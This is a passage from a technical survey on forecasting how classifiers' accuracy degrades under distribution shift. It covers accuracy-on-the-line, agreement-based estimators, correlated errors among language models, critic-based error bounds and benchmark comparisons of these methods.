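The last factor is the overlap between the classifier's direction and a random one. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for d = 100,000. This is small enough to ignore, which leaves a line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. In one simulation the slope was 0.7, so a benchmark accuracy of 95% (1.645 on the probit scale) corresponds to an out-of-distribution accuracy of 87.5% (0.7 × 1.645 = 1.15).

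The derivation holds only if Δ is unrelated to θ. If an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the models, the line disappears. If the models have learned from other data with information about the shift, they may lie above the line. The noise must also keep the same shape. Miller and colleagues checked this condition on CIFAR-10 by replacing Gaussian noise that was equally strong in all directions with noise that had the same covariance as the images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

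The model is only an illustration. Its line always passes through 50% on both axes, while the CIFAR-10 models in the table lie on a line with a slope near 1 and an intercept of about −0.45. Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra have proposed a more general condition: a weaker model should seldom be right where a stronger one is wrong, and distribution shift should not greatly change how often this happens.

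### Models above the line

Once there is a line, a model's distance from it becomes interesting. Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced the term effective robustness in 2020 for a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its benchmark score:

effective robustness = acc_new − line(acc_bench)

The line comes from ordinary models trained only on the benchmark's training data. With a probit shift of −0.45, for example, a CIFAR-10 model that scores 93.5% on the original images should score about 85.6% on the new ones. If it scored 90% on the new images instead, its effective robustness would be the difference, 4.4 points. A model can therefore have high accuracy on new data but no effective robustness, if its benchmark score is high enough to predict that accuracy.

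For a forecaster, effective robustness is the line's prediction error, and it is largest for models that have been trained on other data. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and for the satellite images, but followed a different one for the wildlife photographs. They suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may have made the networks more robust to changes in camera angle, which matters for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images with no training on CIFAR-10 also deviated from the line, and their accuracy fell less between the original and re-made test sets. Since nothing in their training favoured the original images, the drop that remained shows that the new images are somewhat harder. These deviations make forecasting harder now that most models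 start from a pretrained network, because a line fitted to one kind of model may not apply to another.

### What the line leaves open

If out-of-distribution accuracy rises linearly with benchmark accuracy, benchmark scores are enough to rank models by their out-of-distribution accuracy. Predicting a model's actual accuracy also requires the line's slope and intercept, which are estimated from labelled out-of-distribution data.

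Two models can be enough to fix them. On ImageNet, the best model tested by Recht and colleagues went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of −0.30. For a much weaker model that used no neural network and scored 35.1% on the original images, it predicts 25.3%. The true figure was 24.1%. (The line on the ordinary scale, with its slope of 1.11, predicts 18.8%.)

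But anyone who has the labels can measure a model's accuracy directly. The line saves work only when someone else has the labels or they are no longer available. For example, if a hospital publishes the accuracy of five older models on its own patients, any developer can use a sixth model's benchmark score to predict its accuracy on those patients, and the hospital doesn't have to share any scans.

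A forecaster without such results could use the line from a similar shift. If we apply the CIFAR-10 shift of −0.45 to ImageNet, the forecast is 3 points too low for the best model and 5 points too low for AlexNet. A forecast of no change would be 11 points too high for the best model and 12.5 points too high for AlexNet. The CIFAR-10 shift therefore gives a better forecast, but the same team made both test sets in the same way, and few shifts have such a similar counterpart.

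The photograph classifier has a benchmark accuracy of 90%, or 1.28 on the probit scale. On a line with slope 1, that same score corresponds to 80% accuracy on the new images if the intercept is −0.44, and to 68%, as under the new labelling rule, if the intercept is −0.81. Researchers can estimate the slope and intercept without labels by using agreement on the line, the finding that the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line as their accuracy.

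### When the better score is the worse sign

A negative slope would be more harmful than an unknown one, because a developer who chose the model with the highest benchmark score would get the one with the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues found a negative slope on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten pretrained networks and repeatedly retrained only the last layer of each, with different random seeds and for 1 to 10 passes through the data. Within almost every network, longer training slightly raised benchmark accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

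Benchmark accuracy varied little, so they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range of accuracy, which made the pattern obvious. In some networks, accuracy on the two datasets rose together up to a point, after which further gains on the benchmark came with lower accuracy on the new hospital's data.

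Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such patterns because of how they sampled models. When the team kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward slopes vanished, and the points formed a vertical line like the one in an earlier study. A study that keeps only the models with the best benchmark score can also miss a trade-off, because it discards the models that could reveal one.

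Few developers train models with this penalty, but Teney and colleagues also tested standard training methods on five further datasets and found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four. One was Waterbirds, where the background suggests the wrong kind of bird in some test photographs. They argue that models can use features that correlate with the label on the benchmark but mislead elsewhere. They proved that adding one such feature to a linear regression can lower its error on the benchmark and raise its error on new data.

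#### Noisy labels

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spurious features alone may not be enough to make the correlation between benchmark and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. The researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region was spuriously correlated with the label. With clean labels, the two accuracies still rose together. The researchers then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The correlation turned negative among networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but stayed positive, though weaker, among those that stopped short of a perfect fit. On coloured handwritten digits, the correlation was positive with little label noise and negative with more.

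The proof concerns a linear classifier that relies partly on k nuisance features, which have no bearing on the true label. The shift adds a random amount to each of these features and leaves the useful ones alone. Three conditions must hold:

1. The classifier gives every one of the k features a weight between τ and M in absolute value.
2. On average, the shift pushes against those weights, by γ per unit of weight.
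3. The scores of inputs that the classifier assigns to the positive class are at most C, which is less than kτγ.

The shift then lowers the score by at least kτγ on average, enough to make it negative. Random variation could still rescue the answer, but it grows only with √k, while the average push grows with k. A standard bound on sums of random variables shows that a correctly classified positive input becomes an error with probability at least

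1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

where σ measures the spread of the change in each feature. With 100 nuisance features, all weights at 0.1, γ = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and C = 1, the probability is at least 86%. With 200 such features it is above 99.9%.

Label noise matters because the useful features predict the right label, so the classifier has to use nuisance features to memorise wrong labels. A larger training set helps the classifier use the useful features, which raises benchmark accuracy. But it also contains more wrong labels, so the classifier relies on more nuisance features to memorise them, which lowers accuracy on the new data. Sanyal and colleagues observed both effects in simulation.

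Corrupting labels with probability 0.5 is extreme, and the result depends on fitting the noise perfectly. But a developer can check for label noise and a perfect fit without new data. A training accuracy of 100% on labels known to contain mistakes is a reason to distrust the line.

### Are benchmarks with a line too easy?

Florian Wenzel and colleagues, in a large study that Teney and colleagues quote, "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". Some datasets in the study showed no clear trend, but none showed a downward one. Sanyal and colleagues also interpret the evidence as showing that the line holds on most datasets, though not all. Teney and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. On this evidence, a forecaster who knows only that a shift comes from one of the common benchmarks should expect a positive slope.

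Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is common because of how people built the benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the background will do well on such photographs and badly on a cow in the desert. If most cows in the new data are also on grass, relying on the background does no harm, and the models that exploit it best may score highest on both datasets. The line then does not predict how well they would do in the desert. According to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, many popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test.

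According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), in a better test, features that correlate with the label without causing it must either reverse that correlation in the new data or become much less informative. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

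Models with higher benchmark scores can also score higher on the new data overall but lower on part of it. Suppose model A scores 80% on a benchmark and model B scores 90%. On ordinary new photographs they score 75% and 88%, but on photographs with misleading backgrounds they score 50% and 40%. If 30% of the new photographs have misleading backgrounds, A scores 67.5% overall and B scores 73.6%. The benchmark ranking matches the overall ranking on the new photographs, but it is reversed on those with misleading backgrounds.

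Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks and found subsets of the standard out-of-distribution data where higher benchmark accuracy went with lower accuracy on the subset. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the data. A search over so many possible subsets will tend to find some with this pattern by chance, but these are harder to dismiss as flukes because they are large and their images are related in meaning.

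The rarity of inverse correlation among benchmarks therefore supports using benchmark scores mainly when the new data differ in many small ways, as in the re-made test sets. It gives little support when a forecaster has a specific reason to expect a reversal, such as a hospital that labels its scans differently or a customer whose photos show cows on a beach.

### Models with nearly equal scores

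Even a strong linear relationship between benchmark accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy may not help a developer choose between the final candidates. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared 3,000 versions of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on ImageNet and eight shifted or deliberately difficult variants of it. They measured association with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They describe the τ between benchmark accuracy and performance on the variants as consistently low. It was highest on ImageNet-P, where the images change least.

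This looks like a contradiction of accuracy on the line, but the pools are very different. The ImageNet models tested by Recht and colleagues had accuracies from 21% to 83%. Within each of the three families studied by Ho and colleagues, benchmark accuracy covered a range of only 1.39 points on average, while accuracy on the shifted data covered 3.8 points on average and as many as 11.85. A line that predicts new accuracy to within a point or two has an excellent R² over the first pool and tells us almost nothing about the second. (The 3,000 networks also share the weights of three large parent networks, so they are less varied than separately trained models would be.)

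In the same study, the number of parameters in a model had an average τ of 0.36 with performance on the variants, so it put about 68% of pairs of models in the right order. It did better than seven scores, all more elaborate, that researchers had designed to pick good architectures without training them. How many numbers a network uses to represent each piece of an image was a better predictor still, with an average τ of about 0.45. But the results varied widely between variants. For the number of parameters, τ was 0.59 on ImageNet-A and −0.08 on ImageNet-D, a set of difficult computer-generated images.

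### The shape of the score distribution

Two models with the same benchmark accuracy may have different margins, and the one with narrower margins seems more likely to fail when conditions change. Baweja (2026), in *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, tested this idea on detectors of satellite navigation interference, such as jamming and spoofing (broadcasting counterfeit signals). The study tried to predict the drop in AUROC, the chance that an attack gets a higher score than a clean signal, rather than the drop in accuracy.

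In the simulation, the new attacks were weaker than the benchmark attacks, so their scores were closer to those of clean signals. If attack scores and clean scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. If weaker attacks halve d′, AUROC changes as follows.

| d′ on the benchmark | Benchmark AUROC | AUROC after the shift | Drop |
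|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A detector that does no better than chance on the benchmark has no accuracy to lose on out-of-distribution data, and one that separates the classes by a very wide margin loses little. Detectors between these extremes lose the most. Two detectors with benchmark scores of 0.98 and 1.00 can drop by very different amounts.

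Baweja computed six statistics from each detector's benchmark scores, including the AUROC, the overlap between the scores of attacks and clean signals, and the tail margin (the distance from the 95th percentile of the clean scores to the 5th percentile of the attack scores). A seventh statistic came from making a slight artificial change to the data. A linear regression on these statistics then predicted the average drop for a detector that was not used to fit it.

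Over 13 simulated detectors, the R² for predicting the drop in AUROC was 0.47. The benchmark AUROC had the largest weight, partly because the drop is defined as the benchmark AUROC minus the later AUROC. Without the benchmark AUROC, R² fell to 0.34, and overlap and tail margin became the most important statistics. As expected, detectors with more overlap and a smaller tail margin tended to have larger drops. For a type of attack left out of the fitting, R² was 0.46 with the benchmark AUROC and 0.27 without it.

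These forecasts were still rough. Their typical error was 0.028, compared with about 0.038 for a forecast of the average drop. Even under the most severe shift, the average drop was only 0.064.

The method did much worse on real signals. Baweja applied it to data from a 2024 field campaign that recorded four kinds of attack. The shift was from a stationary to a moving receiver. For unseen detectors, R² was 0.11, which was better than chance but reduced the typical error by only about 6% compared with forecasting the average drop. For unseen types of attack, R² was −0.25, so forecasting the average drop would have been more accurate. Baweja attributes this failure to how differently the four attacks work.

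Another set of recordings shows how a wide benchmark margin can mislead. In the simulation, detectors failed because the attacks became weaker. Here the spoofer became stronger, and at full power AUROC fell below 0.5 because the counterfeit signal looked healthier than the genuine one. A wide margin protects a detector when attack scores move towards clean scores without reaching them, but it can't guarantee anything when they move past them.

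## Agreement and disagreement between models

A neural network usually starts training with random weights and sees the training examples in random order. Two copies of the same network trained with different random seeds usually reach similar accuracy but make some of their mistakes on different inputs. Wherever they give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Counting these disagreements requires no labels, so it might be a way to estimate how often the network errs on new data.

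In principle the count could be very misleading. If both copies get 20% of inputs wrong, they might never disagree, because they make identical mistakes, or they might disagree on 40% of inputs, because they never err on the same one. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is close to the error rate itself. They trained pairs of networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. Networks that differed only in their initial weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the two networks also had separate training images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. (Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported the match for separate training sets in 2020. That it nearly holds for networks with the same training data was the surprise.)

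### The disagreement equality

Jiang and colleagues call this match the generalization disagreement equality:

E[disagreement(h, h′)] = E[error(h)]

Here h and h′ come from two independent runs of the same training procedure, and the averages are over all possible runs. The equality holds on a dataset if the ensemble of all runs is calibrated there. The ensemble's probability for a class is the share of runs that choose it, so calibration means that if 90% of runs answer "cat" on each photograph in a group, 90% of those photographs show cats.

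For two classes the proof is short. Take the inputs on which a share q of runs answer "class 0".

1. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, a share q of these inputs belong to class 0, and a run gets them wrong with probability 1 − q. The rest belong to class 1, and a run gets them wrong with probability q.
3. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.9, both rates are 18%.

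Since this is true for every q, it is true for the whole dataset. If calibration is imperfect, the gap between the two rates is at most the ensemble's calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 test, this limit was 9.8 points for the first kind of pair and 4.4 for the second, well above the actual gaps of 3.0 and 1.2.

Two copies of the photograph classifier disagree on 5% of sharp images and 30% of blurred ones. The benchmark is 80% sharp images and 20% blurred, so the overall disagreement rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%, which matches the error rate. The new images are 40% sharp and 60% blurred, so the disagreement rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20%, and the forecast accuracy is 80%. If the labelling rule for blurred images has changed, the copies' answers and the forecast stay the same, but the true accuracy is 68%. The ensemble is then no longer calibrated, and it is impossible to detect this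 from its answers alone.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular because checking calibration on new data requires labels that the forecaster lacks. They also show that the disagreement rate is the ensemble's own prediction of its error, so it is related to average confidence. With 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration worsened as disagreement grew and was worse overall on a shifted dataset. The theory is therefore weakest on the inputs that matter most to a forecaster. Jiang and colleagues accept the point about labels.

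The equality still holds under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on one of the four styles in PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. Disagreement roughly matched error on nine of the twelve shifts. It failed to match on the shifts from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches and from sketches to photographs. Unlabelled test images would have given a forecaster no warning of these failures.

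Agreement seems able to rank models even when calibration is poor. In their large test of forecasting methods, Yu and colleagues found poor calibration on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and worse calibration on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. Agreement still ranked models with a ρ of 0.926 on the renditions and 0.979 on the cells.

### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming that it equals accuracy. They compared pairs of networks with different architectures, whose agreement can be well above or below their accuracy. But where accuracy is on the line, so that benchmark accuracy predicts new accuracy linearly on the probit scale, agreement on the two datasets also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreement line can be fitted without labels for the new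 data:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on the benchmark.
2. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree on the benchmark and how often they agree on the new inputs.
3. Put these rates on the probit scale and fit Φ⁻¹(agr_new) = a · Φ⁻¹(agr_bench) + b.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line.
5. Forecast each network's accuracy as acc_new = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(acc_bench) + b).

Suppose the two copies of the photograph classifier agree on 90% of the benchmark images and 80% of the new images, while two weaker networks agree on 86% and 74%. Agreement falls by about 0.44 on the probit scale for both pairs, so the agreement line has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.44. The classifier's benchmark accuracy is 90%, so the line predicts 80% accuracy on the new images. The new labelling rule would move the accuracy line but not the agreement line.

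This version is called ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, replaces the common intercept b with one for each pair:

b(h, h′) = Φ⁻¹(agr_new(h, h′)) − a · Φ⁻¹(agr_bench(h, h′))

It then assumes that the pair's average accuracy, on the probit scale, follows the line with that intercept. Each pair gives one equation with two unknown accuracies, and least squares solves all the equations together. This requires at least three networks.

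Step 4 is the method's built-in check. On six of the eight main shifts, R² was at least 0.97 for both accuracy and agreement. It was lower on Camelyon17, which has tissue images from a new hospital (0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement), and on iWildCam, which has wildlife photographs (0.74 and 0.42). A forecaster without labels would have seen the poor fit for agreement and known not to trust the line, whereas none of the confidence methods includes such a check.

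Checking that agreement follows a straight line doesn't show that accuracy follows the same line. On CIFAR-10.2, a re-made test set, both fits had an R² above 0.99, but their slopes differed by more than chance would explain. For a network with 90% benchmark accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line predicts 75.7%.

The table gives mean absolute errors from 2022, in points. The last column takes the agreement rate itself as the forecast.

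| New data | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-made test set) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (re-made test set) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (re-made test set) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| RxRx1 (cells) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

At the time, these forecasts were the best label-free ones on most of the shifts, and their advantage over ATC came largely from low-accuracy networks. On the cell data, the plain agreement rate was off by 8.7 points, although Yu and colleagues found that it ranks models there almost perfectly.

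The method can be used with a single training run instead of dozens of trained networks. Baek and colleagues saved copies of one network at intervals during the run and compared them with each other. Their accuracy forecasts were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and, for another network, by 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. The method requires neural networks. Under artificial fog, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement followed a different line. Baek and colleagues do not prove why the accuracy and agreement lines should match.

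### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, which developers fine-tune for their own tasks. Fine-tuned copies begin with the same weights and change only a little, so they may make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways to make the copies differ. The copies can start with different random weights in the last layer (the "head", which turns features into answers), train on the same data in different orders, or each train on a different random tenth of the data.

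The table shows ALine-D's errors as percentages of the true score, so a forecast of 55% when the true score is 50% counts as a 10% error.

| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
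| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only random heads worked reliably. With the other two methods, the copies agreed nearly as often on the new data as on the benchmark, so the agreement line lay close to the diagonal and predicted too small a drop in accuracy. By contrast, for networks trained from scratch, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement matched error most closely when the networks were trained on different data. The three methods differed most where only the head was trained, as on the photographs, and less where fine-tuning changed the whole network.

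On language tasks, a forecaster can also mix foundation models. The accuracies of fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and several other models lay on one line, and their agreement followed the same line. With mixed models and random heads, ALine-D had an error of 3.6% on the Reddit questions, compared with 19.1% for ATC. On ImageNetV2, where all the models were heads on a single image network, ATC had the lower error, at 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D. These comparisons include only shifts on which agreement had an R² above 0.95.

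The method was unreliable for models used without fine-tuning, which is how people commonly use large language models. It is also untested on long written answers, where it is less clear what would count as agreement.

### Shared errors

The main objection to all these methods is that a mistake both models make counts as agreement, and the trouble with fine-tuned copies is one example. In a two-class task, if each model has an error rate e and both are wrong on a share b of the inputs, they disagree on a share 2(e − b) of them. This equals e only if b = e/2, so the disagreement equality requires the models to share exactly half of their mistakes, rather than to make errors independently.

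With two classes in the photograph task, each copy gets 30% of the blurred images wrong, and both are wrong on 15%. If both were wrong on 25% instead, they would disagree on only 10%, and the forecast accuracy would be 90% when the true accuracy is 70%. Agreement on the line is less sensitive to shared mistakes because it uses the change in agreement between two datasets, so models that share many mistakes on both datasets can still give the right line. It tends to overestimate accuracy when models share more of their mistakes on the new data than on the benchmark.

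Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

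Kim and colleagues also used one strong model's answers to grade other models. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the strong model counted as correct, and underestimated the accuracy of even stronger models. Kim and colleagues recommend using some true labels to correct the scores for each pair of models.

Polling more models may not improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

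Some methods assume that errors are independent given the right answer, and for these the damage is easy to calculate. Take three models with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on questions with two options. If their errors are independent, they agree in pairs on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions. Write mᵢⱼ for twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The accuracy of the first model is then

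½ (1 + √(m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃)) = ½ (1 + √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24)) = 90%

provided that the models do better than guessing. No labels were necessary. But if shared mistakes raise each agreement rate by 10 points, the same calculation gives 95%, 88% and 79%, so every model looks better than it is.

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, fit a model of this kind to the answers of nine small language models and use the estimated reliabilities as weights when combining the answers. The combined answers were right on 76.9% of 1,560 questions, about 2 percentage points more than the best single model, and weights fitted to labels were not significantly better. Agreement can therefore be enough to show which models deserve more trust. However, Rozza and colleagues warn that the estimated reliabilities need not equal the models' true accuracies, which a forecaster needs.

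These studies suggest that models from different developers or with different architectures can still make the same mistakes. None of the studies follows the same models from a benchmark to shifted data, so they don't measure how much shared errors would distort a forecast of degradation. The rate of shared errors can depend heavily on which models are compared. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases where at least one is wrong. On a set of hard science questions, this rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models.

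### Training a critic to disagree

Instead of hoping that a second model errs differently, a forecaster can train one to disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg call this model a critic and use it to put an upper limit on the error. The critic c learns to give the same answers as the model h on the benchmark and different answers on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two disagreement rates:

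Δ(h, c) = disagreement_new(h, c) − disagreement_bench(h, c)

If the critic happened to be the true labelling rule, Δ would be exactly the degradation. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic they find has a discrepancy at least as large as the true rule's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error_new ≤ error_bench + Δ(h, c) + √((n_bench + 4n_new) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_bench · n_new))

where Δ is now the value measured on the samples and the last term allows for their size. With 10,000 inputs in each dataset and δ = 0.01, that term is 3.4 points. With only 68 new inputs, as in some of their tests, it is at least 18.

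In the photograph example, the worst critic that can distinguish only sharp images from blurred ones agrees with the model on every sharp image and disagrees on every blurred one. Its discrepancy is 60 − 20 = 40 points, so with large samples the error is at most 50%, which is no better than the older distance bound. On real data the new bound is usually much tighter, because it concerns one model instead of every pair of classifiers, and because Rosenfeld and Garg restrict critics to linear functions of the model's features or logits.

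The bound also assumes one labelling rule for both datasets. The 50% limit happens to hold for the relabelled photographs, where the error is 32%. But if the new rule labelled every blurred image differently from the model, the error would be 62%.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that the critic is often too pessimistic. Where the old and new data overlap, it is trained to agree with the model on benchmark inputs but disagree on similar new ones. Their overlap-aware version trains another classifier to tell the datasets apart, and the more a new input resembles the benchmark, the less weight it gets in the critic's training. They assume that the model's errors within the overlap make up no larger a share of the new data than of the benchmark. Outside the overlap, they keep the assumption that the critic is at least as bad for the model as the true rule.

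The photographs violate the assumption about the overlap. Every new image is of a kind that the benchmark contains, so the assumption implies an error of at most 10%, but the actual error is 20% because the harder kind has become more common. The weighting reduces this problem in practice, because a blurred image would get a weight of 0.75, which is enough for the critic to keep disagreeing on such images.

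Mishra and Liu compared the bounds with ordinary forecasts on a wide range of image shifts and one set of online comments. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the forecast.

| Method | MAE (points) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.9 | 10% |
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| COT | 7.0 | 25% |
| Critic on features | 28.4 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.3 | 99% |
| Overlap-aware critic on features | 25.4 | 99% |
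| Overlap-aware critic on logits | 11.9 | 93% |

An unbiased forecast would be too optimistic about half the time, but ATC and COT were too optimistic in more than 70% of cases. The critics are more cautious, but their average error is larger. A clinic that requires 80% accuracy could act on a guarantee of 82%, but it would learn very little from a guarantee of 55%. The overlap-aware critic on logits reduces this error by about a fifth, but its limit fails in roughly 7% of cases instead of 1%.

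The table leaves out models whose training deliberately made benchmark and new data look alike in feature space. A critic that uses these features can't easily treat the two datasets differently, so it underestimates the possible error. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure. On these models, coverage fell to 75% for the critic on logits and was 73% for the overlap-aware version.

Another weakness is how the critic learns. Training can't maximise disagreement directly, because the number of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so it optimises a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the substitutes behind both bounds can miss the maximum even with unlimited data. With ten classes, the original critic should disagree on any input that is more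 common in the new data than in the benchmark, but it learns to agree unless the input is at least 1.8 times as common. Mishra and Liu saw too much disagreement in the overlap, and this result shows that there can also be too little, which makes the limit look tighter than it is.

Marchant and colleagues propose another substitute, −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the model's answer. It provably leads to the maximum discrepancy in the ideal case. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it found the larger discrepancy in almost 80%, and its limits were generally more reliable. For small values of δ, the limits from both versions still failed more often than the stated probability allows.

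## Kinds of change on which forecasts succeed and fail

Each of these methods did well on some datasets and badly on others, and the papers that proposed them mostly used different datasets and models. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu and colleagues compared ten of them on the same 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, 27 of images and two of text. They count a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation ρ between its scores and the models' true accuracy is above 0.7.

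The table shows six of the methods on twelve of the datasets, and its last column counts all ten methods. Neighbourhood invariance (NI) makes slightly altered copies of each input and measures how consistently the model classifies them. The energy column refers to meta-distribution energy.

| Dataset | What changes | ATC | COTT | Agreement | NI | Nuclear norm | Energy | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
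| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.93 | −0.83 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.83 | −0.70 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 | −0.78 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 4 |
| PACS | Style | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.77 | −0.74 | 5 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.56 | −0.57 | 2 |
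| RxRx1 (cells) | Laboratory batch | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.54 | 0.88 | −0.89 | 6 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| TerraInc | Camera location | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 0.22 | −0.88 | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 1 |
| CelebA | Subpopulation | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Subpopulation | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1 |

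Agreement is above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. NI is above 0.7 on 15 of the 27 image datasets, and none of the other six methods exceeds 0.7 on more than seven. The four best methods work on quite different principles, so the results don't favor one approach.

The energy column looks like a complete failure largely because of the sign. On 23 of the 29 datasets, the energy score falls as accuracy rises, so even a strong relation gives a negative ρ. These negative values also lower the averages across methods. On CIFAR-10-C, reversing the sign for energy would raise the average of the ten methods from 0.75 to 0.91. But a forecaster can't reverse the sign everywhere, because on the other six datasets, including CheXpert, the score rises with accuracy.

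Some methods also did much worse in *ODP-Bench* than in the 2025 comparison by Deng and colleagues. DoC had an average ρ of 0.935 over six ImageNet shifts in that comparison, but 0.34 in *ODP-Bench* on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. One reason may be that *ODP-Bench* describes DoC as the change in average confidence alone, without the benchmark accuracy that the original method includes. That can't explain the drop for the nuclear norm, whose ρ on ImageNet-A was 0.839 in Deng and colleagues' comparison and 0.135 in *ODP-Bench*. The two studies also used different pools of models, which can change a rank correlation.

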